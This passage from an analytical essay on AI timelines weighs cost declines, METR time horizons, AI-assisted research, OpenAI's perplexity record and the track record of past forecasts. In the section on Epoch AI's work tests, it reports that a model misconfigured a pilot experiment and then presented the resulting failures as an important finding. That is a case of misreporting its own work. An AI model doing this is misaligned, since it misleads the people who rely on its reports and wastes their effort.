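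Those sales don't yet pay for the research. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. The company says it is growing rapidly. 爱范儿 reports that chips, power and data centres are getting more expensive, and that the electricians who build the data centres are harder to hire.

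Investors could lose patience, as Congress did with fusion in the 1980s. Customers may also decide that the best models cost more than they are worth, as they did with faster aircraft. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks.

But a few customers may be enough. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) predicts that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a small number of fields, such as chip design, finance and software, where better answers are worth a lot of money. If so, developers could fund research long before most workplaces find the best models worthwhile. If spending fell, research would slow down, but companies could still sell their existing models, whereas a fusion company that runs out of money before building its first plant has nothing to sell.

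### How fast the price is falling

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has been falling by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75 percent on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

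In Roodman and Bye's comparison, this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as the fall for lithium batteries. They didn't include solar power, but the cost of solar systems fell about fivefold between 2010 and 2020. At 13-fold a year, the price of a given AI test score falls fivefold in under eight months.

Prices are falling, but how fast is much less certain. Epoch AI earlier estimated that they fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites other researchers who found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one mathematics test and only about a threefold fall on another. Roodman and Bye found that the rate also slows over time, with the price of a newly reached score falling 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest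 that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

In the comments, a reader, Nils Lehr, objected that investors allow AI companies to sell at a loss, so subsidies may explain part of the fall in prices. They probably explain little of it. If OpenAI's whole third-quarter loss were a discount to its customers, its prices would have to be about 2.1 times as high to cover its costs. Prices falling 13-fold a year drop by a factor of 2.1 in about three and a half months.

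A stronger objection, from another reader, is that finishing real work also requires repeated attempts, checking, and a person to approve the result, and the price of all that may be falling much more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that developers have reached many of their highest scores by using more expensive models. The newest abilities can therefore stay expensive even as the price of last year's falls almost to zero.

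The 13-fold figure also cannot be compared directly with solar power's experience rate of 23 percent, because it is a fall per year, not per doubling of output. If the cumulative use of AI grew tenfold a year, the implied experience rate would be 1 − 13<sup>−1/3.32</sup>, or about 54 percent. If use grew a hundredfold, it would be about 32 percent. Both are higher than solar power's rate, but calculating them this way means attributing every improvement to growing use, including those from better chips and algorithms that might have come anyway.

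### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon by comparing them with skilled people on the same tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

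Long horizons are hard to measure because few test tasks are that long and people have not completed all of them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, reports that the February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR added longer tasks partly to deal with this problem.

Checkable tasks may also be the ones on which AI improves fastest. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy for code and mathematics and hard for work like choosing a research direction. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Separately,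 Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's work with what OpenAI and Google report about tasks inside their own companies. One extrapolation gave September's best models a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's, which puts the companies' estimates at about 12 and 9 minutes. He also says OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

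That gap is partly a reason to doubt the extrapolation, not METR's measurements. METR's 27 hours is for a 50 percent success rate, and a model's horizon at 80 percent is always shorter. The difference is large in OpenAI's own results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their horizon at 50 percent is therefore probably a couple of hours, at least ten times the 12 minutes at 80 percent. Employees may also give the agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

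Even so, a couple of hours in OpenAI's offices is far less than 27 hours on a test. The extrapolated trend is a fair guide to future test results, but anyone who uses it to predict the automation of real research has to allow for this gap. Nobody knows whether the gap will close.

### Does AI speed up AI research?

Solar power had a feedback loop between prices and sales, and fusion has none yet. AI may have a stronger one than solar power did if models can help build better models.

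The developers' evidence conflicts. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's newest model scored above the previous trend, but the report credited this to more computing power and investment in the organisation. However, in an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

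Kavukcuoglu may have been thinking of newer models than the ones in the October report. If not, the report deserves more weight, because it rests on measurements, while he was giving an interview as an executive with a product to promote. AI could also write most of the code without speeding up research much. For example, if writing code takes a fifth of the time between an idea and a better model, and the rest goes to running experiments and deciding what to try next, making the coding instant would make the whole process only 25 percent faster.

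METR reached a very different conclusion about Anthropic, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own research was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. Mowshowitz writes that a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

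Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret much of it. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a LessWrong user, found that the remaining data could be explained quite well by a single jump when Anthropic introduced a larger type of model, if the trend also became 1.63 times as steep. That is still an acceleration, and within METR's range, but a company can get a larger model by buying more computing power.

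A one-time doubling of speed would turn ten years of expected progress into five. The explosive growth that Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about would require each improvement to speed up the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research. The evidence from Anthropic is consistent with the start of such a process, but Google's October report is not.

### OpenAI's training record

The most striking new evidence of acceleration comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki's post includes OpenAI's record of log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.99 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among e<sup>0.99</sup>, or 2.7, equally likely continuations. A value of 0.76 lowers that number to 2.1.

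Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI says a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. It also thinks a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the record. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one.

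In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the record as confirmation that pretraining is not levelling off. That is right for 2026, but the earlier years look very much like a plateau. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. OpenAI's models still became far more capable over that period, because OpenAI trained them further after pretraining and taught them to reason at length before answering. Someone tracking only log-perplexity would have missed this progress, and by late 2025 would have had good reason to expect the plateau to continue.

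The sudden change might be partly an artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out. OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company also changed how it divides text into pieces, which can affect the score.

Another difficulty is that neither METR's capability index nor Epoch AI's shows the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested on 5 December that this is because models differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning. Capability tests reward this skill, but log-perplexity doesn't measure it. METR calls this a hypothesis and has reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual reports. Until somebody tests it, the record is good evidence that one part of AI development has sped up, but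 it doesn't show that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

### A goal without a threshold

Fusion researchers know what triple product they must reach, so anyone can see how far each machine is from the goal. AGI has no such threshold. The business professor Ethan Mollick has called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", while others looking at the same model would say AGI is still far off.

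Because AI has no such threshold, a model that falls short of AGI can still be worth a lot of money, whereas a fusion plant that produces slightly less power than it uses is worthless as a power plant.

It also affects dates less than it seems to, if the trend continues. Suppose AGI required a particular time horizon. The table compares how long it would take to get there from the 27 hours that METR measured in November, at the current pace and at the seven-month doubling time of earlier years.

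| Horizon required | Doublings from 27 hours | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | 34 months | 67 months |

People could disagree by a factor of more than a hundred about the horizon that AGI requires, and at the current pace their dates would differ by only about two years. But this calculation doesn't show whether any horizon on checkable tasks would be enough. If AGI depends on judgement that the tests don't measure, it could take much longer to arrive than the table suggests.

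Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, distrusts extrapolation for a related reason. He thinks it works well for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but not for tasks it can't do at all. For instance, a 2016 list of important AI abilities left out programming, mathematics and answering questions, which are now among the main uses of AI.

Erdil starts from the human brain instead. He estimates that it performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and about 10<sup>24</sup> in its first 30 years. Developers already have that much computing power, and on most tasks they have as much data as a person sees in a lifetime. They lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution used at most 10<sup>45</sup> operations to find one, and Erdil guesses that AI developers had used between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup> by early 2025.

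Erdil assumes that the amount of computing power developers need is equally likely to fall anywhere between those figures on a logarithmic scale, and that their total will grow a thousandfold by 2030. Starting from 10<sup>30</sup>, they would cover 3 of the remaining 15 powers of ten, giving them a 20 percent chance of success. Starting from 10<sup>26</sup>, they would cover 3 of 19, or about 16 percent. He halves the result to 10 percent to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

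The brain therefore gives AI a very rough version of fusion's threshold. But physicists can calculate the required triple product to within a small margin, while Erdil's range for the missing algorithm covers at least 15 powers of ten. OpenAI's log-perplexity scale may prove more useful, but so far people have only matched abilities to scores after the fact. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The range from 0.70 to 0.68 will test whether OpenAI can predict them.

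### Work that still needs correcting

The best evidence that AI may share the problem that delayed self-driving cars comes from Epoch AI, which tested models on its own work, including research planning, data analysis and design. It graded them on the requirements it would expect an employee to meet. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of these on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes.

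Some of the mistakes were basic. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, even though its own setup had caused them. An employee who relied on that report could have spent days following a false lead.

Hong (2026) repeated the test in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although their scores on Epoch's index of test results are about the same. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and choose their own output over better work by people.

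An AI system can score 82 percent on average and still complete no tasks, because every part of a task has to be acceptable. If a task has 20 parts and each has an independent 82 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 2 percent. If each part has a 99 percent chance, the chance that all are right rises to 82 percent. By this arithmetic, most of the increase in finished work will come as scores approach 100 percent, so a steady rise in scores could lead to a sudden jump in what companies can automate.

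Epoch's method also makes progress look slower than it is. The group dropped its basic chart task after Fable 5.1 learned to do it, so the test contains only work that models still fail. But Epoch's researchers know AI unusually well and can explain a task precisely, so models might do worse for an ordinary employer.

If Christiano is right that most jobs leave time for checking, a model that needs correction can still save time, and unreliability will hold AI back less than it did self-driving cars. OpenAI's researchers seem to find such models worth using, since Udinmwen reports that some of them use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day. But checking takes skilled people, who can each check only a limited amount of work.

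### Scores by milestone

Most of these scores depend on the milestone. To demonstrate AGI once, a laboratory needs fast research and enough money, while the system's price and ease of customisation hardly matter. A product has to be reliable, and mass use depends on reliability, price and customisation. AI most resembles solar power in its falling price, which is therefore mainly a reason to expect existing abilities to spread quickly.

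The evidence behind the features is also uneven. Researchers have tested size, complexity and customisation against the costs of energy technologies, and cost trends on a wider range of products. Investment, early sales, fast iteration, a clear goal and reliability come from explanations of why particular technologies were early or late, and none of the studies discussed here tested whether they predict outcomes in a new set of cases. Adding up the rows of the table would therefore give a meaningless total.

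| Feature | AI in late 2026 | Fusion | Solar power | Support for using it to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit size | Tiny copies, huge data centres | Very large plants | Small panels | Tested on energy costs |
| Complexity | Simple training method, poorly understood result | Very high | Low | Tested on energy costs |
| Customisation | Low for the model, often high for the customer | Intermediate | Low | Tested on energy costs |
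| Time between attempts | Months | Years or decades | Short | Explains particular cases |
| Investment | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year | About $9 billion of private money from 2021 to 2025 | Small until governments subsidised it | Explains particular cases |
| Sales before the main goal | Tens of billions of dollars a year, at a loss | No electricity sold | Satellites and remote equipment | Explains particular cases |
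| Feedback loop | Estimates range from no significant speed-up to about double | None yet | Lower prices led to more production | Tested only for learning from production |
| Measured trend | Price of a fixed score falls 13-fold a year | No magnetic machine has beaten the 1997 record for gain | Costs fell 15 percent a year from 2010 to 2020 | Tested on costs up to 20 years ahead |
| Clear goal | No agreed threshold for AGI | Physical threshold | Cheaper than other electricity | Explains particular cases |
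| Reliability | Below Epoch's employee standard on every task | No power plant to test | Proven in long use | Explains particular cases |

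## How have forecasts about AI turned out?

Past forecasts about AI may be the closest reference class, but each side of the debate can cite them as evidence. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s expected human-level machines decades too soon, and well-known figures in AI have made similar mistakes in the past ten years. Since 2022, cautious forecasters have made the opposite mistake, expecting AI to take years longer to pass tests than it did.

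### Early optimism

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues sought funding for a workshop at Dartmouth College the following summer, which launched AI as a field. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They predicted only "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems, although people often remember the proposal as a promise to build a thinking machine in one summer.

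Herbert Simon, who took part in the workshop, was much bolder. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and more than sixty years later they still can't.

Later forecasters tried to calculate a date for AGI from the number of operations the human brain performs each second. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted the late 2020s. Their predictions look reasonable today only because they agree with many current forecasts, which may also be wrong.

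In a 2012 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' predictions were much like everyone else's. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, describes a similar pattern called Platt's law, which holds that people always expect transformative AI in about 30 years. That is soon enough to interest an audience, but the forecaster will usually have retired by then. If people choose a timeframe because it sounds reasonable, their predictions carry very little information about AI.

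### Radiologists and programmers

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Within a few years, software matched radiologists on some narrow tests of reading scans. But in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had been talking only about reading scans, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

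In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it might be "writing essentially all of the code". He expected programmers to keep deciding what the code should do.

By September 2025 this was clearly false for the software industry as a whole. In October Amodei said it was true within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. He hadn't specified whose code he meant, so his supporters and critics can each choose the reading that suits them. The twelve-month forecast was also too early for the whole industry, although AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies.

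AI researchers also saw a case for faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls finding some fairly compelling arguments that AI's time horizon could reach eight hours by August, when the actual time horizon was a little over two hours. Some people were disappointed even though time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 210 days historically.

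### The 2022 tournament

AI specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave AGI a 9 percent chance of arriving by 2030, while superforecasters gave it 1 percent. The tournament's 169 participants also answered questions with much earlier deadlines. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups were surprised by how well AI did. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

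| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |

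Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now trust the specialists more on AI tests. The olympiad result alone favours them by 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four rows gives about 65 to 1, but that figure is far too high because the same improvements in language models led to all four results.

The tournament's participants treated AI too much like fusion, but they treated carbon capture too much like solar power. The superforecasters' median forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost much less than it did.

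Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across the 38 questions settled so far. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The Institute also found no clear link between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views about long-term risks. The olympiad forecast is therefore good evidence that superforecasters underestimated AI in the short run, but weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

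The superforecasters' long-range answers were also hard to reconcile. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that they gave about a 20 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070, defined mainly as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour. The second definition may be stricter, but that forecast also covers twenty more years.

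### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high school history essay. When Alexander graded the answers in June 2023, six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six were late. The researchers had correctly predicted 2023 for the history essay.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and this time the forecasts were much less accurate. All nine of the milestones that Alexander could grade came earlier than forecast. For eight of them, the researchers had thought there was less than a 10 percent chance of success so soon. AI had already reached some of them before the survey. A program had beaten top professional poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and reached five more milestones, which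 the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suggests that the researchers were partly picking a number of years that sounded about right. Over the six years between the surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later. If people always say that a fairly hard task will take about six years, they will be right when it is six years away and far off when it is six months away. The 2016 researchers may therefore have been lucky with the timing of Grace's survey.

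Other dates moved earlier. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066. In 2022 they expected this in 2037, and AI had done it by 2026.

Grace also asked two questions about human-level AI: when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they could do the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the answers should be close, but in 2016 they were 77 years apart. The 2022 and 2023 dates come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

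| Survey year | Every task | Wait | Every occupation | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2138 | 122 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years |

The predicted date for machines being able to do every task came forward by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. Under Platt's law the wait would have stayed the same, so the law doesn't describe these answers well. But changing the question's wording still moves the date by much more than a year of rapid progress did, so neither column is very reliable as a prediction of a particular decade.

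### A curve that levelled off too soon

The Wharton forecast from early 2026 was that time horizons would level off, but the next model released was already above the forecast's curve. One model is weak evidence, since METR's estimates have wide margins of error. By November, however, METR was reporting faster growth than before.

The default rule in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* is that an unexplained trend will continue for about as long as it already has. Under this rule, if a trend has lasted *T* years, the chance that it will last at least *t* more is *T*/(*T* + *t*). Counting from 2019, the rapid growth of AI had lasted seven years by 2026, which gives a 50 percent chance that it will last at least seven more and a 22 percent chance that it will last less than two.

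The answer depends heavily on the starting date. Time horizons began to grow faster around 2024. If we count from then, there have been only two years of growth, and the same rule gives a 50 percent chance that the faster pace will end within two more. Choosing between the two starting dates requires deciding which trend matters, which is another form of the reference class problem.

### What the biological anchors got wrong

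In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a report estimating when AI developers could afford to train a human-level system. Cotra guessed how much computing this would take from several comparisons with biology, or "biological anchors", such as the computing power of the human brain. Cotra then projected that developers' "effective" computing, which counts both the computing they buy and how efficiently their algorithms use it, would reach the required amount in about 2050.

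Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews Cotra's report using data she didn't have. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly close. Her main mistake was about algorithms, which she expected to become 30 percent more efficient each year but which became about 200 percent more efficient. Overall, effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she forecast.

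Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years, an efficiency gain of about 72 percent a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for a goal that nobody has reached, when she should have assumed faster progress. She had warned readers that she had researched this part of the model least.

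A simplified calculation shows how much the mistake about growth matters. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times as much effective computing as the best model of 2020 used. Developers would reach that level in about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, but in about 12 years at 10.7-fold growth. A tenfold mistake about how much computing AGI needs would move the date by less than two years at the slower rate and less than one year at the faster rate. The growth rate therefore had much more effect on the answer than the strange biological comparisons that critics spent a lot of time on.

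A later model of the same type, by Tom Davidson, gives a date of about 2030 when its growth rates are corrected, though this is still only a forecast. Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was wrong, but no one can say the same of the 2050 date until AGI arrives. Cotra made a similar mistake to the solar cost modellers, who also assumed that a measured trend would slow down.

### Forecasts for 2025

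In a survey AI Digest ran at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people predicted how AI would do over the next year. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were much more optimistic about AI than most forecasters. Epoch AI reviewed the results.

| Question | Earlier value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
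| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7 percent | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35 percent | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5 percent | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24 percent | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
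| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4 percent | 2 percent | About 0.6 percent |

The forecasts of test scores were very good, and only the one for Cybench missed by a lot. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so a good forecast of next year's scores doesn't show whose timeline is better. Someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think those scores have little to do with AGI.

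The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave an out-of-date starting figure. Epoch AI estimates that the companies' revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which from that base would have given at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

### Do tests fall early and effects arrive late?

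The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. If he is right, test results should have come earlier than forecast, and products and economic effects later. The table sorts the main forecasts by type.

| Type | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Simon and Newell: chess champion by 1968 | 29 years late |
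| Test | Researchers in 2022: nine milestones | All early |
| Test | Tournament in 2022: four results | All better than most participants expected |
| Test | Survey for 2025: five scores | Four above the forecast, one below |
| Product | Sergey Brin: self-driving cars for ordinary people by 2017 | Three years late, in one area |
| Product | Amodei: 90 percent of code by September 2025 | Late across the industry |
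| Economic effect | Hinton: no need to train more radiologists | Has not happened |
| Economic effect | Survey for 2025: company revenue | Almost twice the forecast |
| Social effect | Survey for 2025: public concern | Less than a third of the forecast |

AI has passed recent tests earlier than forecast, but it was mostly the cautious forecasters who were wrong. The optimistic respondents to the 2025 survey were about right. The pattern is also fairly new, since Simon and Newell's chess forecast was too early.

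The evidence on products and effects is weaker. The forecasts by Brin, Amodei and Hinton are famous misses, so they aren't a fair sample. Only the forecasts of revenue and public concern come from a set of questions chosen in advance, and they missed in opposite directions. Revenue measures what customers pay, which may be much more than what they gain.

People are not good at judging how much AI speeds up their work. Sarma and colleagues describe an early 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Later tools are much better, but the trial is a good reason to distrust forecasts of AI's economic effects based on users' impressions.

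Patel's rule therefore works better for replacing workers than for selling AI. A company can buy an AI subscription in minutes, but a hospital that wants to replace a radiologist has to find a system that can do the whole job.

### How forecasters keep changing their minds

In 2025 and 2026 many forecasters moved their dates later, then earlier again. At the start of 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected strong AGI in July 2031. About a year later they expected it in November 2033, according to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and publishes research on AI. One reason for the later date was that new "reasoning" models had improved largely by spending more time on each question, and developers couldn't afford to keep increasing that time as quickly.

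Then coding agents became much more useful. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* reports that only one of the people it tracks moved their forecast earlier during 2025, but that everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. A forecaster who has accounted for all the evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next change. Such long runs of changes in one direction suggest that many people react slowly to the evidence, or to one another.

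The AI Futures Project, a small group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, changed its dates in the same way. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. That was the group's most likely year, but its members' median dates were somewhat later. In December 2025, the group's new model put the automation of coding three to five years later than before. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for this forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

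The milestone in these forecasts is an "automated coder", which an AI company would value more than all its human software engineers. In August the group added a simple way to estimate its date. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made programmers twice as fast, that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast, and that the gain over working without AI doubled every five months. The gain is the speedup minus 1, so it has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives an estimate of May 2028.

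If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast in August, the top of the range in a METR study that the AI Futures Project cites, an automated coder would arrive a year later. If the gain doubled once a year instead of every five months, it would arrive in late 2030. The assumption that the gain will keep doubling at a steady rate matters even more, and nobody has much evidence for it.

The group has also checked its 2025 scenario against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By August the group's estimate was 70 to 90 percent. The group's largest error was overestimating public concern about AI, which was also the largest error in the AI Digest survey.

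On 10 November the group made its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is a system that a company would rather have than the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

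The group changed its mind because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly thanks to AI. That change relied heavily on one assessment that outsiders can't check, although the group already expected automation within a few years.

### 2027 or 2050?

A panel of AI experts and superforecasters gave much later dates in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that does better than 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

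The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters gave the same chance and a date of 2047. Reports often leave out that these dates assume it happens before 2100. Allowing for the chance that it doesn't, the experts' figures imply about a 40 percent chance by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the chance reaches 50 percent between those years.

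The 2027 and 2050 forecasts differ partly because they define the milestone differently. A system could take over research inside one AI company well before a commercial product could outperform most lawyers, accountants and teachers at a reasonable price. But the AI Futures Project expects automated research to improve AI at almost everything else within a few years. Most of the panel must either doubt this or expect automating research to take much longer.

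The panel has already been too cautious on one short-term question. It expected the best time horizon at an 80 percent success rate to rise from 1.5 hours to about 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts expected eight hours by 2030 and the superforecasters by 2028, although the superforecasters had been the more cautious group in the 2022 tournament.

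## How can one forecast when the classes disagree?

A forecaster who doesn't know which past technologies AI resembles can still give a probability. They can base it on several reference classes at once, on how long something has already lasted, or on a weighted average of separate forecasts for each class. But all of these methods depend on choices that people with short and long timelines would make differently.

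### Counting the years without AGI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began, who has since learned only how much effort researchers were making and that they had not yet built AGI. Davidson asked what chance this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036, defining AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

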